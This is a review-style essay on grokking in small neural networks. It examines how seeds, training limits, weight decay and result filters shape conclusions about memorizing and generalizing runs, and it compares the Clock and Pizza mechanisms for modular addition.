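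This means that reporting a seed doesn't guarantee a repeatable result. It also affects what a network learns when both runs succeed. The model card for 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition* describes two runs on addition modulo 113 with the same settings, seed and training pairs. A network that adds by rotation usually places the numbers on several circles, each with its own frequency (the number of times the sequence of numbers goes around the circle). One run ended with four frequencies and 100% held-out accuracy, the other with five frequencies and 99.84%. The model card attributes the difference to the order of addition on the GPU. Two runs are too few to show how common this is, but they show that repeating a run with the same seed may not reproduce the network that someone analysed.

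The Glimmer researcher withdrew three conclusions drawn from the project's early results. The first two were that changing the thread count cut success from 95% to 55%, and that running on a GPU suppressed grokking, with 45% against 95% on the CPU. Both effects vanished once the researcher compared many seeds in pairs. The third was that the network could not learn the harder task, since it had failed in all ten runs. The write-up attributes all three errors to the choice of seed, but the third was due to the weight decay, and the network began to succeed when the researcher raised it. Running another hundred seeds at the original setting might only have made the false conclusion look firmer.

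### Comparing networks that generalized with networks that memorized

Because training succeeded with some seeds and failed with others, the researcher could use the failed runs as a control group. The comparison included 42 networks trained on addition modulo 7 and 42 trained on addition modulo 10. For each network, the researcher recorded the score it gave the correct answer for every pair in the addition table. The researcher then used a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern down into waves, to measure how far a single wave dominated this grid of scores.

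Networks that generalized had more periodic outputs than networks that memorized. At modulus 10, the generalizing networks averaged 0.21 on the periodicity measure and the memorizing networks averaged 0.06. The correlation between periodicity and held-out accuracy was 0.65 at modulus 10 and 0.37 at modulus 7.

The result is less informative than it looks. As the researcher acknowledges, the answers to modular addition repeat regularly across the table, so a network that gets them right will have a periodic output almost by definition. The groups were also very uneven. At modulus 7, 39 networks generalized and three memorized, while at modulus 10, five generalized and 37 memorized. A few unusual networks could therefore change either correlation a good deal.

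In the best-known account of modular addition, a network that has grokked arranges its embeddings of the numbers in circles. Surprisingly, the researcher found almost no relation in Glimmer between circular structure in the embeddings and generalization at either modulus. Any periodic pattern these networks produced arose later in the calculation. Glimmer's embeddings may be too small to form clean circles, since they use only 16 values for each number, compared with 128 in many studies of grokking.

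Circles are also easy to miss. The networks that 575-lab describes have four circles of roughly equal strength, so a standard plot of the two directions in which the embeddings vary most captures only about 30% of the variation. In such a plot, the fully grokked network looks like an untrained one. Plotting one frequency at a time reveals clean circles. The Glimmer researcher instead measured how strongly the embeddings concentrated on particular frequencies. But a modulus of 7 allows only three distinct frequencies and a modulus of 10 only five, so a network that used several of them would not look very concentrated by this measure. The finding is therefore good evidence against a single dominant circle in this small network, but weaker evidence against several.

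### Runs that had not grokked when training stopped

Censoring distorted the averages in Janati and colleagues' comparison of optimizers. It also distorts any formula fitted to grokking times, because runs that end before grokking have no grokking time to include.

Suppose five runs with weak weight decay would grok after 60,000, 90,000, 140,000, 200,000 and 260,000 steps, an average of 150,000. If training stops at 150,000 steps, only the first three have a recorded time, and their average is about 97,000. If runs with strong decay take 20,000 steps on average and all grok before the cutoff, strong decay is 7.5 times as fast, but comparing only the recorded times makes it look less than five times as fast. Censoring removes more runs where grokking is slow, so it tends to make the effect of a hyperparameter look smaller than it is.

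Computer scientists who predict how long programs will run have the same problem. *Algorithm Runtime Prediction* (2012) warns that treating slow runs as faster than they were biases both the data and the predictions downwards. Counting unfinished runs at the limit, as in the optimizer comparison, is a partial remedy if the researcher states that the result is an average up to that limit. This average is 118,000 steps in the invented example. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026) reports this kind of average with a limit of 50,000 epochs, along with the average for successful runs and the number of runs that succeeded.

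Kataria fitted a law for grokking time to a large sweep of 384 settings, with one run for each and a limit of 150,000 steps. According to the law, the number of steps is proportional to

width^−0.27 × training share^−2.04 × learning rate^−0.50 × weight decay^−0.64

Doubling the share of pairs in the training set therefore makes grokking about four times as fast, while doubling the network's width makes it only about 1.2 times as fast. The runs behind the law were these:

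| Outcome | Runs | Used to fit the law? | Used in the check for censoring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grokked within 150,000 steps | 297 | Yes | Yes |
| Had not grokked by 150,000 steps | 59 | No | Yes |
| Training broke down | 28 | No | No |

The check used a survival model, a statistical method that can use the fact that a run needed more than 150,000 steps. Each hyperparameter changed grokking time in the same direction as before. This supports the directions of the effects, but it does not show that the exponents would stay the same. The law describes how long grokking takes in runs that grok within the limit.

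Kataria goes further and proposes that below a weight decay of about 1.0, generalization is suppressed no matter how long training lasts. A study that capped training at 150,000 steps cannot establish this. The law predicts that cutting the decay from 1.0 to 0.1 makes grokking take more than four times as long, so some of the 59 unfinished runs may have needed more steps.

The sweep had only one run per setting, so Kataria repeated ten settings with five seeds each. The standard deviation of the grokking times was typically 8% of their average, and Kataria reports a maximum of 18%, for a setting near the boundary where some runs don't grok in time. However, the paper's list of the ten settings includes one at 68%, where only four of the five runs grokked. That setting had the strongest weight decay in the sweep and 97% of the table to train on, conditions in which grokking should have been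 fast and reliable.

A grok-rate can depend heavily on the epoch limit, as it did for Opus and Lu's networks. Of the 16 trained on 30% of the pairs, 11 succeeded, first reaching 50% held-out accuracy between epochs 28,861 and 37,838. With a limit of 28,000 epochs, the result would have been 0 of 16. With a limit above 40,000, some of the other five might have grokked too, as Opus and Lu acknowledge. The networks trained on 25% of the pairs all failed, but they too may have needed more time. If Kataria's law held for these networks, which are of a different type, the smaller training set would raise the average grokking time from about 34,000 epochs to 49,000, well beyond the limit.

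Truong and colleagues proposed a more detailed law for the delay between memorizing and generalizing. They add up the squares of all the weights to get a single measure of size, V. Weight decay shrinks V by a roughly constant fraction at each step, and the network generalizes at about the time V falls to a critical value, V*. The delay is then

ln(V at memorization / V*) ÷ (2 × κ × learning rate × weight decay)

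The constant κ, about 0.25, accounts for V shrinking about four times more slowly with AdamW than weight decay alone would suggest. At the main setting, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, V has to fall from about 11,800 to 2,501, which gives a predicted delay of about 3,100 steps. The actual delay was around 3,000 steps.

The law's two constants were set using ten runs, and the law was then tested on 46 others. Its predictions were off by 23.3% on average, or 17.7% for the 26 runs in which only the learning rate and weight decay differed from the main setting. That is impressive for delays ranging from about a thousand steps to more than 40,000. But all 56 runs had grokked, so the test shows that the law can predict when a successful run will generalize, but not that it can predict whether a run will generalize at all.

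The test could not include the runs with a weight decay of 0.01, because none of them grokked within 50,000 steps. With that decay and the same V as at the main setting, the formula predicts a delay of about 300,000 steps. The law is therefore consistent with these failures, but the runs would have looked the same at 50,000 steps if the networks were never going to generalize. The slowest setting in the test had a typical grokking time of 45,550 steps, close to the limit. Only two of its runs were included, compared with three for each of the other one-layer transformer settings. If a third run needed more than 50,000 steps, its absence would make the setting look faster than it is.

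In the same paper, Truong and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with 30 seeds to measure κ. They first excluded ten runs that either had not grokked in time or did not show the expected smooth shrinking of V. When they reexamined the runs, they found that 29 of the 30 had reached 95% held-out accuracy at similar times, between 2,040 and 4,240 steps. In nine of these 29, the weights had then shrunk too far and slowly grown back. During that regrowth, accuracy stayed slightly below the 99% required to count as grokking, which delayed the official grokking time to as late as step 46,880.

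With a 95% threshold, the team could include all 29 runs, and κ rose only from 0.358 to 0.370. The filter had hardly affected κ, the number they wanted to measure, but it had hidden a kind of behaviour that occurred in almost a third of the networks.

### A superposition model with 20 seeds

Training outcomes can also be unreliable in toy tasks other than modular arithmetic. In May 2026, a forum post described an informal experiment on the kind of network that Elhage and colleagues used to study superposition. In the textbook course of training, the network stays on a plateau and then jumps to making full use of its two dimensions. The experimenter trained 20 networks with standard settings, changing only the seed. Only about a quarter showed this pattern, and about one in five got stuck in a worse arrangement.

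A quarter of 20 networks is only five, so the true share could easily be a tenth or nearly a half. The count also depends on what the experimenter accepted as a clean jump, and a network that missed the jump did not necessarily reach a poor solution. The post is one person's report on one configuration, so its figures should not be applied to superposition models in general.

More usefully, the experimenter also compared these runs with networks in which no jump was expected. The experiment tested the local learning coefficient, a measure of a network's effective complexity that some researchers hope will reveal when new structure forms inside it. In the runs with a clean jump, the measure was higher at the jump than at other moments. But when the experimenter changed the data so that superposition did not develop, the measure drifted about three times as much during training as it had at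 the standard setting. Someone who had looked only at the clean jumps would probably have trusted the measure.

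## What is inside networks that memorized or only partly generalized?

A grok-rate shows how many runs failed, but not what those networks learned. A network that gets only 10% of the held-out pairs right may have learned nothing general, or it may have learned a correct procedure whose answers are overridden by memorized ones. Researchers who want to know how common a mechanism is among failed runs have to tell these cases apart.

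### Competition between two circuits

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that a memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit compete inside a single network. A circuit here is an internal mechanism that turns inputs into answers. Both circuits get the training pairs right, but only the generalizing one also gets the held-out pairs right. Each contributes to the scores the network gives the possible answers, so the stronger circuit has more influence on the result.

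Two pressures determine how strong each circuit becomes. Once a network gets all its training pairs right, it can still reduce its training error by giving the correct answers even higher scores. This usually takes larger weights, but weight decay pushes the weights down. Training therefore favours the circuit that produces high scores from small weights. Varma and colleagues define a circuit's efficiency as its output strength per unit of weight norm (a measure of the overall size of the weights).

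If the generalizing circuit is more efficient but slower to learn, the network memorizes first, and training then gradually shifts weight to the generalizing circuit, which produces grokking. The team tested this in a simulation with two ready-made circuits whose strengths could change. Generalization came late, as in grokking. When they made the generalizing circuit less efficient than the memorizing one, the network never generalized. When both circuits could grow equally fast, it generalized without a delay.

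The number of training pairs determines which circuit is more efficient. A memorizing circuit has to store every new pair, so it needs larger weights as the training set grows, while a generalizing circuit already gets the new pairs right. In an invented example, the generalizing circuit always needs a weight norm of 20 to produce scores of a given height, while the memorizing circuit needs 10 for 500 pairs, 20 for 1,500 and 30 for 3,000. Memorization is more efficient below 1,500 pairs, and generalization is more efficient above that. Varma and colleagues call this crossover the critical dataset size.

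To check this, they needed networks that contained only one of the circuits. They produced purely memorizing networks by training on random answers, which follow no rule. They produced purely generalizing networks by using large training sets and keeping a network only if more than 95% of its output fitted the wave pattern that the rotation mechanism produces. This is a legibility filter, since it would exclude a network that generalized but produced a different pattern. As predicted, the memorizing networks needed larger weights when they had more pairs to store, and the generalizing networks did not. However, results varied a good deal between seeds, and some memorizing networks were more efficient than some generalizing ones.

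If this account is right, memorizing runs fail to generalize for two reasons. A network whose training set is above the critical size may only need more time, but below that size weight decay favors memorization, and longer training will not help. Varma and colleagues put the critical size for their transformers on addition modulo 113 somewhat below 1,500 pairs. The networks that Opus and Lu trained on 25% of the same table had about 3,200. If a similar critical size applies to them, the 16 that failed probably needed more training.

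Varma and colleagues' explanation relies on weight decay, but Power and colleagues' division network grokked without it. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete, and suspect that ordinary training has an effect like weight decay's, but weaker.

### Reversed and partial grokking

The theory led Varma and colleagues to predict that a network could lose its ability to generalize, which they call ungrokking. They trained networks on the full table until accuracy was perfect, then continued training on a small part of it. When that part was small enough, accuracy on the removed pairs fell almost to zero, while accuracy on the remaining pairs stayed perfect. The drop came at a fairly sharp threshold in the size of the remaining part, and changing the strength of weight decay hardly moved that threshold. The theory predicts this too, because weight decay penalizes both circuits.

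Near the critical dataset size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, so the team also looked for networks that had generalized only partly. They trained ten seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs. At least six of the 200 runs (3%) ended with intermediate held-out accuracy, 83% in one case, which the team calls semi-grokking. They chose the sizes to make semi-grokking likely, so this rate is weak evidence of how common it is elsewhere.

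Many other runs were only temporarily in between. One stayed near 55% for about ten million passes through the training data before it reached 100%. Varma and colleagues guess that with more training, many of the partly generalized networks would have generalized fully, and many of those that had not generalized at all would have generalized at least partly.

The amount of data a network needs also depends on its earlier training. Networks that started from random weights needed about 2,000 pairs to reach a held-out accuracy of around 70%. Networks that had already generalized kept about the same accuracy with 800 to 1,000 pairs. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical size is an oversimplification, because the starting point affects which circuits the network learns.

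### Finding the neurons that memorize

In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) tried to locate the competing parts of a network with 1,000 neurons, which they trained on a task called sparse parity. Each input is a list of 40 numbers, all either 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of three of them. The network has to learn from 1,000 examples which three to multiply.

At intervals during training, the team removed as many neurons as it could without changing the network's predictions, starting with those that had the smallest incoming weights. Before grokking, the predictions depended on a large part of the network. Afterwards, 6 neurons were enough in three of the five runs, and 8 in the other two. These neurons had been no larger than the others until shortly before the network generalized. They then grew quickly, while the neurons that had been active during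 memorization shrank.

The sizes are a clue to the mechanism, because Merrill and colleagues could construct parity networks by hand with exactly six or eight neurons. They suspect that training finds something similar, although a four-neuron solution also exists and none of the five runs found it. All five runs went on to generalize, so the memorizing part that the team observed may differ from what a network contains when it never generalizes.

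Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, made networks memorize and generalize at the same time. They trained a network with 500 neurons on half the table for addition modulo 97, after replacing 35% of the training answers with random ones. The network can reproduce these roughly 1,650 wrong answers only by memorizing them, so how accurately it reproduces them measures memorization. Its accuracy on the held-out pairs measures generalization.

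The outcome depended on the strength of weight decay:

| Weight decay | Wrongly labelled training pairs | Held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Network reproduces nearly all the wrong answers | Nearly all correct |
| 5 | Network reproduces some wrong answers and corrects the rest | Nearly all correct |
| 15 | Network corrects nearly all the wrong answers | Nearly all correct |
| 20 | Accuracy ends near chance | Accuracy reaches 100%, then falls to chance |

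The network without weight decay would pass any usual success filter, even though it had memorized more than a thousand wrong answers. The network with the strongest decay generalized perfectly at one point, but its weights then shrank until it could no longer do the task. If judged at the end of training, it would fail, and final accuracy alone would not distinguish it from a network that had never learned anything.

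To tell the two parts of the network apart, Doshi and colleagues measured how periodic each neuron's weights were. They applied a Fourier transform to the weights and, from the strengths of the resulting waves, calculated

periodicity = (sum of the fourth powers of the wave strengths) ÷ (sum of their squares)²

The result is 1 if a single wave accounts for all the weights, and 1/97 if all 97 waves are equally strong. In the network without weight decay, the neurons fell into two groups, one with high periodicity and one with low.

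The team then removed neurons one at a time. When they started with the least periodic, the network gradually stopped giving the wrong answers it had memorized but still did well on held-out pairs. When they started with the most periodic, held-out accuracy fell but the network still gave the wrong answers. This is good evidence that the periodic neurons generalize and the others memorize. The division is not perfectly clean, because without weight decay the less periodic neurons also cancel unwanted by-products of the periodic neurons' calculation.

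Removing neurons also revealed memorized labels that had not shown in the network's answers. With a weight decay of 5, the network gave the right answer for many examples that had wrong labels. When the team removed its periodic neurons, the network reproduced more of the wrong labels than before. It had stored those labels, but the periodic neurons, which generalized, had overridden them in the output.

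In failed runs, memorizing neurons may outweigh a generalizing circuit. Doshi and colleagues reported removing neurons only from networks that had generalized, so their results don't show whether this happens. A researcher could test this by removing the least periodic neurons from memorizing networks. If held-out accuracy rose, the networks must have contained part of the general solution.

### What does a memorizing network know?

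A memorizing network may have learned more than a list of answers. Merrill and colleagues also trained transformers on modular addition and division, using three seeds for each. Before grokking, the division networks got almost no held-out pairs right. The addition networks did much better, and their accuracy matched the share of held-out pairs that appeared in reverse order in the training set. They had apparently learned to give 3 + 8 and 8 + 3 the same answer before they learned to add. Merrill and colleagues therefore write that the network is "not exactly memorizing" at this stage.

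This partial knowledge can be enough to pass a lenient success filter. In the Glimmer experiments on addition modulo 10, a network that had memorized its 80 training pairs and learned only that order does not matter would get about 73% of the held-out pairs right on average, given a random split. That exceeds the 70% threshold, so some of the networks counted as successful may not have learned to add.

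It is less clear how networks store their answers, and Varma and colleagues write that they do not understand the memorizing algorithm. To estimate its strength, they subtract the part of a network's output that fits the rotation mechanism's wave pattern and treat the remainder as memorization. They warn that this tends to overstate the generalizing circuit's strength, because both circuits favour the correct answers on training pairs. If a network in a failed run had partly learned a different way to add, the method would also misclassify some of that mechanism's output as memorization.

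### Does memorizing first change what a network learns?

Many of the best-known toy models memorized before they generalized. *Grokking vs. Learning* (Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such networks end up different from networks that learn steadily, with held-out accuracy rising soon after training accuracy. The experiments used the same data and network and changed only the size of the starting weights. Large starting weights led to grokking and small ones to steady learning.

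One task was addition modulo 113. The other used the Ising model, a simplified magnet made of a grid of arrows that point up or down. The network had to decide whether the grid was ordered or disordered. It could use the grid's energy, which is low when neighbouring arrows agree, or its magnetization, the balance of up and down arrows.

The team concluded that both routes lead to the same features. On modular addition, each neuron mostly responded to a single frequency, and average periodicity was 0.43 in the grokked networks and 0.53 in the others. On the Ising task, both groups mainly tracked energy, but this agreement was partly due to the training data. Earlier researchers had found that such networks use a mixture of energy and magnetization, so to make energy the dominant feature, the team included training examples that magnetization would misclassify.

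According to the appendix, many neurons in three of the grokked Ising networks tracked magnetization instead of energy, and one seed repeatedly failed to grok. The main text gives five seeds for the Ising task and ten for modular addition, but the appendix reverses these numbers, so the three exceptions are either 30% or 60% of the grokked Ising group. If the failed seed was one of them, the choice of feature might help explain the failure.

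The two routes did differ in how compactly the networks stored what they had learned. On modular addition, the team could remove more weights from some of the networks that learned steadily before accuracy suffered. This advantage disappeared when the team increased the batch size from 64 to 200, so it does not apply to steady learning in general. Nearly all the networks in both groups generalized, so the comparison is mostly between successful runs and gives little evidence about failed ones.

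### Failed runs as controls

A study of spectral entropy shows how easily a pattern in successful runs can mislead. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, looked for a measurement that would signal that a network was about to grok. They recorded the 128 values that enter a transformer's last layer for each of 512 training pairs. They then found the independent directions in which these values varied and the share of the total variation, p, that lay in each direction. The normalized spectral entropy is

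H = −(sum of p × log p over all directions) ÷ log 128

The entropy equals 1 if the variation in the network's internal values is spread evenly over all 128 directions and 0 if it lies in just one. A fall in entropy therefore means that the variation has become concentrated in fewer directions.

Truong and colleagues trained ten transformers on addition modulo 97, and all ten grokked. Entropy started at about 0.78 and had fallen to between 0.584 and 0.654 by the time a network grokked, with a mean of 0.609. Some networks must therefore have grokked while still above 0.609, although the researchers describe it as a threshold that every network crossed first. A drop of more than 0.05 within five successive checks did precede grokking in all ten runs, by 1,020 steps on average.

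All ten of these runs generalized, so they cannot show whether falling entropy produces generalization or occurs in every network that trains for long enough. The team therefore trained a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simpler network without the transformer's attention mechanism, on addition modulo 41. Its entropy fell much further, from 0.76 to 0.15, but its held-out accuracy stayed near zero for all 80,000 steps. A transformer on the same task grokked after about 1,600 steps.

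The transformer results support using a drop in entropy as an early sign of grokking in similar transformers, although the team notes that ten out of ten is compatible with a true rate as low as 69%. The MLP shows that low entropy is not enough for generalization. It also undermines a rule in the paper's appendix, which predicts failure when entropy stays high for 30,000 steps. The appendix reports that this rule identified all the MLPs that failed to grok, but the rule would have missed this one because its entropy was very low.

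The MLP is an imperfect control because it differs from the transformers in architecture as well as outcome. Truong and colleagues suggest that it failed because MLPs are less suited to learning the necessary waves. This cannot be the whole explanation, since Doshi and colleagues and Manning-Coe and colleagues trained MLPs that generalized on modular addition. Truong and colleagues also do not report the number of MLP runs.

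Transformers that failed would make a better comparison, and another of the team's experiments produced two. In 30 runs, the team blended each example's internal values with a small amount of another example's, which hindered the fall in entropy, while keeping the overall size of the weights on its usual course. Twenty-eight of the runs grokked, on average 8,304 steps later. The other two fitted their training data normally, but by step 50,000 their entropy had not crossed the threshold and they had not grokked. This fits the idea that transformers need low entropy to generalize. However, the team deliberately interfered with entropy in these runs, so the two failures may not resemble transformers that fail on their own.

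A measure of what the internal values represent separated success from failure better. In five transformer runs, the main directions of variation increasingly followed regular waves in the sum a + b, while in the MLP they hardly did. But like the periodic outputs in the Glimmer comparison, this measure is close to being a measure of success itself.

These studies provide limited direct evidence about ordinary failed runs. The Glimmer comparison examined the most such runs, with 40 memorizing networks, but did not work out how the networks stored their answers.

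## Do all networks that learn modular addition use the same mechanism?

Researchers know much more about networks that generalize than about those that fail to. Almost every successful modular-addition network they have analyzed represents numbers as waves. They disagree about whether all these networks use the waves in the same way, and each team's answer depends partly on which networks it kept.

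### Adding by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues gave the first full account of such a network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs for addition modulo 113. The network places each number a on a circle, at the point with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa). Here w is 2πk/113, and k is the circle's frequency. The network then combines the points for a and b to get the angle w(a + b), much as turning a clock hand twice adds the two turns. Finally, it gives each possible answer c a score, called a logit:

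cos(w(a + b − c))

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the correct answer gets the highest score.

With a single circle, some wrong answers score almost as high as the correct one. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 8 × 14 is 112, almost a full turn of 113. At frequency 35, the same answer scores −0.990. When the network adds up the scores from several frequencies, only the correct answer keeps a high total. This network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

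A sum of five such waves accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's logits. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the error considerably, while removing everything else reduced it by 70%. This is strong evidence that the network relied on these waves.

Once they knew which frequencies the finished network used, Nanda and colleagues could look for them in copies saved earlier in training. They defined two progress measures. Restricted loss is the network's error when only the key frequencies remain in its logits, so it falls as the rotation mechanism becomes usable. Excluded loss is the error on training pairs after removing the key frequencies, so it rises as the network comes to depend on rotation for pairs it had memorized. These measures divided training into three phases:

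| Phase | Epochs | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | Training error and excluded loss fell |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, but held-out error stayed high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | The weights shrank sharply and held-out error dropped |

The network's rotation mechanism had therefore formed before its held-out accuracy improved. If training had stopped at epoch 9,000, the run would have counted as memorizing even though the network already contained much of the general solution.

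Both measures use frequencies taken from a trained network that generalized. A network that never generalizes may have no key frequencies to keep or remove. Nanda and colleagues suggest a version that would work on any run, which removes each of the 56 possible frequencies in turn and records the largest effect. They also show that excluded loss did not rise in one typical run without weight decay, which never generalized. This suggests that the network had not started to form the mechanism. They did not reverse-engineer their other failed runs, such as those trained on only 10% or 20% of the pairs.

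The team analyzed one network in detail and checked 31 others more briefly. Four of these differed from the first only in their random seed, and used three or four frequencies each. The other 27 had different settings, such as two layers, a different amount of training data, a modulus of 53 or 109, or dropout in place of weight decay. The team concluded that every network that was trained with weight decay and generalized used some version of the rotation mechanism. But all 32 were transformers with ordinary attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different inputs.

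### The Pizza algorithm

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this rotation mechanism the Clock and describes another, the Pizza. The Pizza also places the numbers on a circle, but it then finds the midpoint between the points for a and b. The midpoints of all pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the centre. These lines divide the disc into slices, and the line the midpoint lies on gives the answer.

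The logit follows from two standard identities for the midpoint's coordinates:

(cos wa + cos wb) ÷ 2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) × cos(w(a + b)/2)

(sin wa + sin wb) ÷ 2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) × sin(w(a + b)/2)

The midpoint is therefore |cos(w(a − b)/2)| from the centre. Its direction is w(a + b)/2, half the required angle, or the opposite direction if the cosine is negative. Doubling the direction gives the right angle in both cases, because the half-turn difference becomes a full turn.

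A network can double the direction approximately by using absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Applied to the midpoint, this gives roughly |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b)). The same calculation with the axes turned by 45 degrees gives the matching sine. Multiplying these two results by cos(wc) and sin(wc) and adding them produces the Pizza logit:

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

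The second factor is the Clock logit. The first depends on how far apart the two inputs are, which makes no difference in the Clock. Here is 10 + 3 on an ordinary 12-hour clock face, where each number is 30 degrees further round than the one before:

| | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Positions of 10 and 3 | 300° and 90° | 300° and 90° |
| How they are combined | The angles add up to 390°, or 30° | The midpoint is 0.26 from the centre, at 15° |
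| Final angle | 30°, the position of 1 | Twice 15° is 30°, the position of 1 |
| Logit for the correct answer, 1 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| Logit for the next-best answers, 0 and 2 | 0.87 | 0.22 |

Both algorithms output 1, but the Pizza's lead over the next-best answers is only about 0.03, compared with 0.13 for the Clock. For 6 + 7, whose points are neighbours, the Pizza's lead is also 0.13. For 4 + 10, the points are opposite each other, so their midpoint is at the centre and every answer gets a logit of zero. Networks reduce this problem by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

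The Clock algorithm has to multiply values from input a by values from input b, which attention can do. The Pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which the network's simple neurons can easily compute. Zhong and colleagues therefore expected networks without working attention to favour the Pizza.

They compared two one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 59. Model A had constant attention, which gives both inputs equal weight, while Model B had ordinary attention. When the team kept one circle of Model A's embeddings at a time, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in its logits and the Clock formula for about 75%. With only its strongest circle, Model A got 32.8% of all sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at certain distances between the inputs, as the Pizza formula predicts. Model B's accuracy did not depend on distance. Model A was thus a Pizza and Model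 B a Clock. (One later sentence in the paper swaps them by mistake.)

A 75% fit is only weak evidence for the Clock, because the Clock and Pizza formulas overlap a great deal. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, the Clock formula explained 81% of the variation in artificial Pizza logits, and the Pizza formula fit artificial Clock logits equally well. The 95% fit in Nanda and colleagues' main network is therefore too high for a pure Pizza. But in four of their 27 additional networks, the fit was only 64% to 74%, which doesn't rule out a Pizza or some other mechanism. One of the four was trained on 80% of the pairs, and the other three used dropout.

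### How attention and width affect the result

Zhong and colleagues defined two measures to classify many networks automatically. The first, gradient symmetricity, compares how a logit responds to small changes in the embeddings of a and b. The Pizza averages the embeddings, so the same small change to either one has the same effect on the logit, whereas the Clock multiplies them, so the effects generally differ. The researchers calculated the cosine similarity between the two sets of effects, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, and averaged it over 100 random combinations of two inputs and an answer. Model A scored 0.99 and Model B scored 0.33.

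Distance irrelevance measures how little the correct answer's logit depends on the distance between the inputs:

distance irrelevance = (average spread among pairs with the same a − b) ÷ (spread among all pairs)

Spread here means the standard deviation of the correct answers' logits. The measure would be 0 if distance alone determined the logit, because all pairs at a given distance would have the same logit. It is close to 1 if distance makes no difference. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85. According to Zhong and colleagues, Pizzas typically score below 0.4 and Clocks above it.

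Zhong and colleagues then trained transformers with attention rates ranging from 0 (constant attention) to 1 (ordinary attention). One-layer networks of width 128 were mostly Pizzas at low rates and mostly Clocks at high rates, with a fairly sharp change in between. When the team varied the width from 32 to 512, wider networks needed a higher attention rate to become Clocks. They suggest that extra width helps the non-attention layers more than it helps attention.

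The boundary has exceptions. "After several tries", the team found a Pizza in a network of width 1,024 with ordinary attention, which shows that this can happen but not how often. They also suspect that some networks are hybrids, in which some circles work as Clocks and others as Pizzas.

### The networks missing from the main figure

The figure showing the change from Pizza to Clock includes only runs that passed two filters. One of these, the success filter, required 100% held-out accuracy after 20,000 epochs. Zhong and colleagues write that most runs met this standard but give no number.

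The legibility filter required circular embeddings. The team took the four main directions in which a network's embeddings varied (its first four principal components) and measured how much of each a single wave could explain. The average, called circularity, had to be at least 99.5%. Most networks fell short:

| Layers in the transformer | Share with circular embeddings |
|---|---|
| 1 | 34.31% |
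| 2 | 9.95% |
| 3 | 11.55% |
| 4 | 6.08% |

The paper describes these as shares of "all the trained" transformers but does not give the number of runs, and it is unclear whether the totals include networks that failed the accuracy test. If the totals exclude those failures, about a third of the successful one-layer networks were circular. That share could be almost 69% if the totals include failures and only just over half of the networks succeeded. The same calculation gives at most about 23% for the deeper networks, so the filter probably removed most of the successful deeper networks either way.

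Including the missing networks could greatly change the estimate of how common each mechanism is. Suppose that a third of successful one-layer networks were circular and that half of those were Pizzas. The share of Pizzas among all successful networks could then be anywhere from 17% to 83%, depending on how many of the other two thirds were also Pizzas. The 34.31% figure is also specific to the mixture of widths and attention rates that the team tried.

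Zhong and colleagues plotted the embeddings of two of the networks they had filtered out. One embedding formed a line, and the other formed a looping three-dimensional curve. The filtered-out networks were more common among deeper transformers and also appeared at low attention rates. Zhong and colleagues left a detailed analysis of them to future work.

The change from Pizza to Clock probably does not depend on the legibility filter. *The Clock and the Pizza* repeats its main figure in an appendix with the non-circular networks included, and describes the result only as noisier. It also reports very similar results for two variants to which the filter could not be applied, because circularity is no longer well defined in them. One variant has separate embeddings for the two inputs, and the other adds an equals sign.

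However, this does not show that the non-circular networks were Clocks or Pizzas. Every network gets a score for distance irrelevance, even one that uses a third mechanism. The two measures can show only which of two known mechanisms a network resembles more.

The paper discloses its filters, and its abstract mentions "even more complex procedures". Later work that cites it can omit that qualification. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls two-dimensional circular structure a "robust empirical regularity" of modular-addition networks. It cites Zhong and colleagues among its sources, although about two-thirds of their one-layer networks failed the circularity test.

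### One abstract algorithm?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clocks, Pizzas and simpler networks all carry out one abstract algorithm. They base this algorithm on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which can be used to find a number from its remainders. Suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder limits it to 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, and the second to 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. Each list is a coset, a set of numbers that leave the same remainder.

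This works because 91 is 7 × 13. A prime modulus such as 59 has no such factors, so McCracken and colleagues introduced approximate cosets, whose members are close together on a network's circle. On one of Model A's circles, which has a frequency of 15, each number is 15/59 of a turn past the one before, so counting up by four makes 60/59 of a turn and ends almost where it started. The numbers 12, 16, 20, 24 and 28 therefore form an approximate coset, and a neuron that responds strongly to 20 also responds strongly to 16 and 24, and somewhat less to 12 and 28.

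Each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and different frequencies produce different groups. When the network adds up the scores from all the frequencies, the correct answer gets the highest total because it is the only one that scores highly at every frequency. McCracken and colleagues call this the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

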